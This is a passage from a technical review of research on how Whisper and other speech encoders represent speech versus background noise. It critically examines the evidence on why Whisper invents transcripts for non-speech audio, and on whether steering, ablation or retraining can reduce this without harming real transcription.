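Projections alone gave the best reconstruction of the mixture but failed to separate its sounds. Only projections combined with swapping separated them reasonably well, but the error in the background still had almost as much power as the background itself. This measure can underrate codecs, because they may produce a similar-sounding recording without matching the waveform exactly. For example, DAC, an established codec, scored −1.6 dB on noisy speech.

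Luo and colleagues also plot the cosines between the two projections, which cluster around zero in a bell curve. They take this to confirm that the projections are orthogonal. As with the phone and speaker directions, though, the clustering could be due to chance. The improvement from adding swapping is better evidence that the two parts correspond to speech and background.

Some codecs before DeCodec also had such a split. *Disentangling speech from surroundings with neural embeddings* (2022) assigned speech and noise to different partitions of a codec's vectors, and *Learning Source Disentanglement in Neural Audio Codec* (2024), which introduced SDCodec, gave speech, music and sound effects separate codebooks.

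An explicit split may not be the best way to recognise speech in noise. Luo and colleagues trained the same type of recogniser on several kinds of features. On noisy speech, it got 23.6% of the words wrong with DeCodec's speech features and 55.1% with those of SpeechTokenizer, a codec trained for speech without a separate background part. With HuBERT's ordinary layer-9 vectors, which aren't divided into speech and background, it got 12.4% wrong. DeCodec was at a disadvantage because it compresses its features into discrete codes, and it had learned from HuBERT's vectors for clean speech.

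### Splitting vectors after training

The codec experiments don't show how easily one can divide an ordinary encoder's vectors. In *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*, Cox and Barker (2026) tried to separate speech content from speaker identity, two properties whose directions the phone and speaker studies had found to be nearly perpendicular. They averaged the last-layer vectors of frozen encoders over each recording and trained a small network to turn each average into two halves of 384 numbers, one for each property.

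They used synthetic speech so that every one of 32 voices could say every one of 256 sentences. In the speaker half, recordings of the same voice should be similar even when the sentences differ. In the content half, the same sentence should be similar across voices. For a recording with vector $a$ and candidates $b_k$, the network assigns candidate $i$ the probability

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(a\cdot b_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(a\cdot b_k/\tau)},$$

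where $\tau$ controls how strongly it favors the most similar candidates. Training raises the probabilities of recordings that match in the relevant property, and a further penalty discourages overlap between the halves.

Cox and Barker tested speaker identity by asking whether two recordings came from the same person. The error rate below is measured where false matches and missed matches are equally common, so guessing gives 50%. For content, they tested how accurately a classifier recognised spoken keywords.

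| Encoder | Test | Original vector | Intended half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | speaker error | 45.5% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| HuBERT | speaker error | 36.4% | 27.2% | 42.6% |
| WavLM | speaker error | 38.7% | 24.7% | 42.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | keyword accuracy | 81.2% | 46.8% | 40.3% |
| HuBERT | keyword accuracy | 95.7% | 89.7% | 85.1% |
| WavLM | keyword accuracy | 96.9% | 93.0% | 84.9% |

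Voices were easier to compare using the speaker half than using the original vector, even though the test used recordings of spontaneous speech instead of synthetic sentences. But the content half was worse than the original vector for recognising keywords. Cox and Barker suggest this is because they trained it to match whole sentences rather than single words. The original vector also gave the keyword classifier twice as many dimensions to use.

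The speaker half still contained a lot of information about words. With HuBERT, it supported 85.1% accuracy on a test with twelve categories, not far below the content half. Cox and Barker conclude that either the test requires little information about content or a substantial amount leaks between the halves. Learning both halves together was no better than learning each separately. Training for a clean split therefore doesn't guarantee one, even when the training data includes every combination of the two properties.

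A module trained this way could fail to split the properties cleanly even if they are separable in the original encoder, because averaging over time discards information and a different training task might work better. The need for training is itself only weak evidence that the encoder mixes them, since even if speech and background occupied perfectly separate subspaces, someone would still have to find out which was which.

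The codec results are also weak evidence of what a recogniser does on its own, because its training, unlike a codec's, does little to reward keeping enough information to reconstruct traffic noise.

A more informative test would measure how complex a module must be to split the representation well. One could train a fixed linear map, a small mask network and a full Sidecar at the same layer of Whisper, using speech mixed with ordinary background sounds, and then repeat the test on the spectrogram. If the linear map worked nearly as well as the Sidecar on Whisper's vectors but failed on the spectrogram, the encoder would have done most of the separating. If only the Sidecar worked, and it worked equally well on both, the Sidecar would have done most of the separating.

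## Does background sound cause invented transcripts, and can it be suppressed without harming speech?

If background sound had its own directions inside Whisper, someone could change the encoder's vectors along those directions while the model runs without affecting the words. Researchers have tried a similar method, called steering, to reduce hallucinations, which are words Whisper transcribes that nobody said. Whisper often writes "thank you" or "thanks for watching" when a recording contains only rain or an idling engine, and steering prevents many of these errors. However, nearly all the tests used either sounds without speech or clean speech, so they provide little evidence about how steering affects speech mixed with background sound.

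### Noise, silence and clip length

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of 301,317 recordings without speech, not counting outputs made up only of punctuation. Most of the recordings came from AudioSet, and 9,301 contained only silence or artificial noise. The researchers excluded all music and any recording whose labels suggested a human voice.

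Most of these words had nothing to do with the sounds. "Thank you" made up 25% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Barański and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's training on video transcripts, which would also explain outputs such as "subtitles by the amara org community". But some outputs were words for the sound. "Meow" was among the most common hallucinations, and recordings of animals often produced "bark" or "woof". In these cases the encoder must have kept information about the type of background sound and the decoder must have used it.

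How often Whisper hallucinated depended heavily on the length of the recording. When Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper hallucinated on 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the 30-second versions. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths. The type of sound mattered less, and rates for six broad categories ranged from 31% to 49%.

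They also added sounds to 80 short speech clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They put the sound before the speech, after it or both, and either let it continue under the speech or kept the speech clean. The speech had about eight times the power of the sound (9 dB). With 30-second additions, Whisper hallucinated in 44.5% of the files when the speech stayed clean and in 46.1% when the sound overlapped it. When the sound overlapped the speech but wasn't added before or after it, the rate was only 0.3%.

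Replacing the added sounds with silence lowered the average hallucination rate only from 21.1% to 17.1%. A long stretch without speech is therefore often enough to cause hallucinations, even with no background sound. Sound did change the kind of error, though. About 80% of the hallucinations with added sound repeated the same text over and over, compared with 34% for silence.

These rates may be too low, because Barański and colleagues counted only such repetitions and phrases from a list of known hallucinations. Louder noise might also cause more invented text during speech than the fairly quiet sounds in this experiment did.

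### What counts as a hallucination?

Whisper has a built-in filter for segments without speech, which relies on two scores from the decoder. One is no_speech_prob, the probability that the decoder gives to the special no-speech marker. The other is avg_logprob, which measures how confident the decoder is in its text. For a transcript of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

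$$l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(y_i),$$

where $P(y_i)$ is the probability of each token given the audio and the preceding text. By default, Whisper discards a segment's text only if no_speech_prob is above 0.6 and avg_logprob is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%. A confident "thank you" survives the filter even when no_speech_prob is 0.9.

Two papers by overlapping teams turn these scores into different definitions of hallucination. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues count a clip without speech as a false detection if no_speech_prob is below 0.5. In their later paper on hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues count every clip that gets past Whisper's filter. With $p_i$ for the no-speech probability of clip $i$ and $l_i$ for its average log-probability, the rate over $N$ clips is

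$$\text{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{p_i < 0.6 \;\text{ or }\; l_i > -1\},$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A clip with $p = 0.9$ and $l = -0.4$ is a hallucination under this rule but not under the rule in *AudioSAE*.

That is probably the main reason the papers report such different starting rates for Whisper small. On the WHAM collection of background noise, the rate is 51% in *AudioSAE* and 67% in the later paper. On FSD50K without the clips labelled as speech, the rates are about 26% and 81%, although the papers may have used different parts of the collection. The gap on FSD50K suggests that Whisper often gives "no speech" a probability of at least 50% but still assigns its text a high enough probability to pass the filter.

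Other definitions give different rates. UrbanSound8K contains 8,732 clips of city sounds, each up to four seconds long. On these clips, Whisper large-v3 has a hallucination rate of 96% under the later rule of Aparin and colleagues. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counts any text as a hallucination and reports 99.97%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76% after discarding text when no_speech_prob exceeds 0.6, however confident the decoder is.

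The reported rate can also depend on whether punctuation counts as invented text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone. The model produced words for 61.9% of the clips and some output, if only a full stop, for all of them. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they measure the same thing.

### Steering a hundred features

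For the steering experiment in *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues used the sparse autoencoders that they had trained on Whisper small. They trained a logistic regression to predict from the SAE features which clips without speech Whisper would mistake for speech. Let $\beta_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in this classifier. For the 100 features with the largest weights in absolute value, they set $s_j = -\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)$, and for all others $s_j = 0$. While Whisper ran, they replaced the encoder's vector with

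$$\tilde h = W_{\text{dec}}(z + \alpha s) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $z$ contains the feature strengths and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. With $\alpha = 1$, each selected feature that predicts a false detection loses one unit of strength, and each selected feature that predicts a correct rejection gains one.

The next table gives false detection rates and the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. MUSAN is another collection of noises.

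| Test | No steering | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN, false detections | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| FSD50K, false detections | 26% | 9% | 1% |
| WHAM, false detections | 51% | 14% | 3% |
| LibriSpeech, word error rate | 5.2% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

Steering at moderate strength removed most false detections and barely affected clean speech, but at triple strength it made the transcripts unusable. The damage depended on which features were steered. Steering 100 features selected on MUSAN instead of FSD50K at triple strength reduced false detections to 4% or less, with a word error rate of 13.9%.

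Inserting the SAE without steering accounted for part of the improvement on WHAM. Aparin and colleagues also describe WHAM as noisy speech with nothing intelligible in it, so some of the detections counted as false may reflect real voices.

It is also unclear which layer they steered. The main results table lists the last encoder layer, but the appendix lists the eighth of 12. Four more encoder layers can still transform the vectors after a change in the eighth layer, whereas a change in the last layer reaches the decoder almost directly.

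The formula for $\tilde h$ shows why success here says little about separate subspaces. The SAE's decoder is linear, so

$$\tilde h = \hat h + \alpha W_{\text{dec}}s,$$

where $\hat h$ is the SAE's ordinary copy of the vector. Apart from any rescaling, steering adds the same vector to every frame of every recording, whether the frame contains rain, speech or both. It doesn't measure how much background is present and subtract that amount. The selected features needn't describe background sound either, because the classifier compared one group of background sounds with another.

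### One direction or several?

Adding the same vector for every clip could work on all sounds if a single direction determined whether Whisper misclassified them as speech. As a simpler alternative to SAE features, Aparin and colleagues tried the difference between the average vectors of clips that Whisper misclassified as speech and clips that it correctly rejected. They calculated this difference separately for each of the three collections and tested each one on all three. The table shows the false detections at $\alpha = 3$.

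| Source of the steering vector | Tested on MUSAN | Tested on FSD50K | Tested on WHAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 27% | 51% |
| MUSAN | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| FSD50K | 28% | 22% | 41% |
| WHAM | 36% | 30% | 57% |

The MUSAN vector improved results on every dataset, while the WHAM vector worsened them on all of them, including WHAM itself. A vector computed as a difference between averages can therefore point the wrong way. For example, if the WHAM clips that Whisper mistook for speech were also louder, the vector might mostly represent loudness.

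The later paper tests prediction across collections. Aparin and colleagues averaged each clip's encoder vectors over time and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the clip would count as a hallucination. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinating clip above a random other clip, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Whisper small, averaged over its layers:

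| Training clips | UrbanSound8K | WHAM | FSD50K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSAN (930) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| WHAM (20,000) | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| FSD50K (40,966) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| All three (61,896) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

On the full test set of 26,963 clips, classifiers trained on all three collections scored 0.76 for Whisper small and 0.77 for large-v3. With SAE features instead of the raw vectors, they scored 0.74 and 0.80. The encoder can therefore be used to predict hallucination moderately well, and Aparin and colleagues report that the last layers predict it best.

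The score of 0.46 is evidence against a single direction that separates hallucinating clips from the rest in every collection. But the MUSAN classifier was trained on only about 744 clips in each round, fewer than the 768 numbers in each vector, so it could easily overfit. The classifier trained on FSD50K is better evidence, because it had plenty of training clips and still scored only 0.62 on WHAM, compared with 0.77 for a classifier trained on WHAM.

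A classifier trained on all three collections did well on each, but this doesn't require a shared direction either. If one coordinate predicted hallucination in MUSAN and another predicted it in WHAM, a classifier that added the two could do well on both.

Clip length, which strongly affects hallucination, may also help the classifier. If the average includes the padding that Whisper adds to short recordings, the average will indicate how long the clip is.

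A steering vector from MUSAN reduced false detections on WHAM, although a classifier from MUSAN couldn't predict them. This may be because the two papers define hallucination differently. Another possible explanation is that a steering vector can push all clips towards "no speech" without distinguishing between them, even if they differ from each other mostly in other directions. So the classifier results don't rule out a shared direction that influences whether the decoder detects speech.

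### Fewer hallucinations, and much worse Chinese

In the later paper, Aparin and colleagues compared two ways of steering on a larger scale. One adds $\alpha v$ to every frame, where

$$v = \bar h_{\text{rejected}} - \bar h_{\text{hallucinated}}$$

is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups of clips. The other changes the SAE features that best predict hallucination:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar z.$$

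Here, $\bar z$ contains each feature's average strength, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If a feature that predicts hallucination has an average strength of 0.2, setting $\alpha = 3$ lowers that feature by 0.6. The method therefore changes weak features less than strong ones, whereas the earlier version changed them all by the same amount.

They also tried multiplying feature strengths, which removed fewer hallucinations when they changed only a few features. Multiplication can't affect a feature that is inactive in a frame, because its strength there is zero.

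They measured speech errors on LibriSpeech and on AISHELL-1, a collection of Mandarin recordings. For Mandarin, they counted wrong characters instead of wrong words.

| Whisper model and change | Hallucination rate | LibriSpeech, easier half | LibriSpeech, harder half | AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 26.98% |
| Small, SAE inserted without steering | 72.61% | 3.67% | 8.94% | 36.04% |
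| Small, difference vector in last layer | 65.55% | 3.53% | 8.75% | 32.95% |
| Small, 25 SAE features in last layer | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 92.98% |
| Large-v3, unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 10.54% |
| Large-v3, SAE inserted without steering | 78.73% | 6.55% | 10.06% | 21.05% |
| Large-v3, difference vector in last layer | 82.37% | 4.11% | 6.73% | 14.21% |
| Large-v3, 10 SAE features in last layer | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 39.27% |
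| Large-v3, 10 SAE features in layers 26 and 32 | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 66.24% |

(The rows without steering average the results of inserting an SAE in different layers.)

SAE steering removed most hallucinations in both models but modestly increased errors on English speech. In large-v3, steering a second layer lowered the hallucination rate by only another 1.7 percentage points and caused many more speech errors, so steering just the last layer seems better. The reported English error rates may also be slightly too low, because Aparin and colleagues monitored speech errors while choosing the settings and don't describe using separate speech recordings for this.

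Mandarin transcription became much worse. Aparin and colleagues attribute some of this to the SAE, which they say was trained on no Chinese speech. Inserting it without steering raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points in Whisper small and 10.5 in large-v3. But steering accounts for most of the rest, since the error rate in Whisper small went from about 36% to 93%. Even the difference vector, which involves no SAE, raised errors on AISHELL-1 in both models, though it lowered errors in large-v3 from 9.3% to 5.6% on another set of Chinese recordings.

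Adding the steering vector to the original encoder vectors would show how much of the damage comes from the SAE. As in *AudioSAE*, steering adds a constant vector, here $\alpha W_{\text{dec}}(s \odot \bar z)$, so the encoder vectors don't have to be replaced with the SAE's imperfect copies. If Mandarin transcription still got worse, the steering direction would be the cause, and "hallucination features" would be a misleading name for features that Mandarin transcription also depends on.

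Without such checks on speech, a low hallucination rate can be misleading. Steering 25 features in Whisper small's first layer lowered the rate to 0.89% but raised the word error rate on the easier half of LibriSpeech to 124%.

SAE steering did better than the difference vector in these tests, but the two methods also used different steering strengths. Applying the difference vector in three layers of Whisper small lowered the hallucination rate to 40.6%, with a 4.98% word error rate on the easier audiobooks. According to *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), SAE steering tends to do worse than other kinds of steering, so its advantage here may not generalize.

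### Is the encoder or the decoder at fault?

Aparin and colleagues argue that the encoder is partly responsible for hallucination, because hallucination can be predicted from its vectors and steering them reduces it. Both findings could also hold if only the decoder were at fault. In their tests, Whisper always picked the most likely next token, so the decoder's text depended only on the encoder's output and the fixed starting instructions. If one clip produced "thank you" and another didn't, the encoder's outputs had to differ, even if the decoder made the mistake. Steering changes the decoder's input, which can prevent a decoder error without fixing the decoder.

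Experiments that change only the decoder are more informative. Wang and colleagues studied the self-attention heads of large-v3's decoder, the units that combine information across the text written so far. Each layer has 20. Wang and colleagues switched off one head number at a time, apparently in every layer, and then tried combinations of the most influential ones:

| Heads switched off | Hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K | LibriSpeech, easier half | LibriSpeech, harder half |
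|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

The paper's conclusion that three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations overstates how precisely it located the problem. The decoder has 32 layers, so three head numbers cover 96 separate heads, and nothing obvious connects head 1 in one layer with head 1 in another. The paper also doesn't compare these three numbers with three random ones. It describes 12 of the head numbers as robust to noise because switching off any of them raised the hallucination rate, but the rate was already 99.97%, so only about three more clips could have produced hallucinations.

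Their next experiment is better evidence. They retrained only those heads, using 105 hours of audio without speech paired with empty transcripts, and froze the rest of the model. After five passes through the data, the hallucination rate was 15.51%, and the word error rates were 2.19% and 4.13%. Since the encoder hadn't changed, its vectors must already have contained enough information to distinguish most city sounds from audiobook speech, but the original decoder didn't use it properly.

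Retraining the whole decoder on the same data reduced hallucinations to 0.01%, but the model then got every word of real speech wrong. A low hallucination rate isn't enough on its own, because a model that never transcribes anything would have no hallucinations.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed the decoder without retraining it. They collected its internal vectors for ESC-50 clips that produced text and for clips that Whisper correctly rejected. They paired these vectors, subtracted one from the other, and found the directions along which the differences were largest. With the rows of $B$ as these directions, they then changed the decoder's vector $h$ to

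$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(hB^{\top})B.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this projects the chosen directions out completely. Unlike the encoder steering, it removes more when the activation has a larger component along those directions. Changing the middle and late decoder layers worked much better than changing the early ones, which had little effect. The chosen setting for large-v3 was four directions in layer 28.

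On UrbanSound8K, which was not used to find the directions, hallucinations fell from 76.08% to 0.87%. The directions transferred much better than Aparin and colleagues' encoder classifiers, perhaps because many different sounds lead to similar states late in the decoder, where the model determines whether to write anything. But the experiments use different datasets and definitions, and Aparin and colleagues measured prediction rather than the effect of an intervention.

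The projection also caused Whisper to reject real speech. On the easier half of LibriSpeech, Whisper rejected 10.5% of the recordings as containing no speech, and the word error rate rose from 4.06% to 12.95%. Most of these errors probably come from entire missing transcripts rather than misheard words. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala applied the projection only if the original no_speech_prob was at least 0.05, Whisper rejected 2.86% of the recordings, and the word error rate was 6.17%. The hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K was then 2.74%.

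Wang and colleagues tested a Conformer that labels audio frames independently instead of using a decoder like Whisper's. It hallucinated less than Whisper, producing text for 13.52% of UrbanSound8K clips. Zolkepli argues that Whisper's decoder is effectively a language model and falls back on familiar text when the encoder provides little evidence of speech. This fits the stock phrases and the hallucinations during silence. The Conformer also had different training data, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect.

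The decoder therefore seems to be the main source of the invented words. The encoder still influences which words appear, as the "meow" transcripts show, and it may sometimes represent a noise as something like speech. But for the sounds in these tests, its output usually contains enough information to reject them as non-speech. This fits Glazer and colleagues' finding that the decoder can write words even when a probe on the decoder detects non-speech.

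### When speech and noise occur together

Telling a jackhammer from an audiobook is easier than deciding whether a faint voice is speaking behind the jackhammer. A vector that pushes recordings towards "no speech" might make Whisper reject noisy speech while it still accepts clean speech by a wide margin. The vector could also alter a weak consonant without changing the no-speech score.

The decoder experiments provide some hints of this. With the projection limited to likely non-speech, Whisper medium rejected 4.1% of the easier audiobook recordings and 10.0% of the harder ones, while Whisper small rejected 0.4% and 2.6%. Large-v3, however, rejected more of the easier recordings (2.9%) than the harder ones (1.4%). The harder recordings also aren't controlled mixtures, so factors other than noise could explain the differences.

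We found no test of hallucination steering on controlled mixtures of speech and background sound. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* reviews work in which steering reduced transcription errors for groups of speakers for whom recognisers work poorly, so steering can improve the recognition of real speech, but that work wasn't about background noise. In the closest comparison, Zhang and colleagues improved audio language models' performance on noisy requests by subtracting noise directions. They looked for directions typical of noise, but not ones that lead Whisper to invent text.

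Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper's turbo model that the company Mesolitica had retrained on Malay speech and on audio without speech. Retraining reduced the share of environmental sounds for which the model wrote words from 80.7% to 9.3%. But on 1,200 recordings of speech mixed with noise, its word error rate rose from 36.1% to 58.7%.

Nearly all of that increase came from a few transcripts in which the model kept repeating itself. When Zolkepli removed the roughly 1% of recordings in which the model repeated a token at least six times in a row, the error rate fell to 25.6%. That is lower than the original model's 36.1%, but Zolkepli doesn't report the original model's error rate after the same filtering. So learning to ignore non-speech audio may not have made the other noisy recordings harder to transcribe.

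When a synthetic voice actually said phrases that Whisper often hallucinates, such as "thank you for watching", the retrained model recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the original. Zolkepli takes this as a sign that the model had learned to write less text in general instead of learning to recognise speech. Specialising in Malay may explain much of the drop, though, because the test covered 83 languages.

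To teach large-v3 both skills, Zolkepli retrained it in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 synthetic recordings of such phrases. Adding the recordings reduced the words written for real audio without voices in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recovery of the spoken phrases in 32. The model that Zolkepli considers best wrote words for 47.8% of the voice-free recordings, down from 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, up from 69.8%. Many of the voice-free recordings were in the test because large-v3 had written words for them, which helps explain the high starting rate. The word error rate on audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

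Suppressing hallucinations therefore needn't make Whisper worse at transcribing the phrases it tends to invent, but it had a drawback elsewhere. The number of trainable parameters implies that Zolkepli changed attention layers in both the encoder and the decoder, so the result doesn't show which one learned the distinction.

A test of steering on mixtures would need to count invented, wrong and missing words separately. If steering removes ten invented words from a pause but also deletes ten quietly spoken words, the word error rate stays the same even though the transcript has lost real speech.

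Barański and colleagues tested remedies on speech with added sounds, but none changed Whisper's vectors. When the sounds overlapped the speech, the word error rate was 112.0%, which is possible because invented words count as errors. A neural denoiser didn't help with hallucinations, which makes sense if long stretches without speech are enough to cause them. Cutting out those stretches with Silero, a separate speech detector, reduced the word error rate to 10.8%. Also removing repetitions and known hallucinated phrases from the transcript reduced it to 9.4%. Cutting the audio and editing the transcript don't remove the background underneath the speech, so the encoder still processes it.
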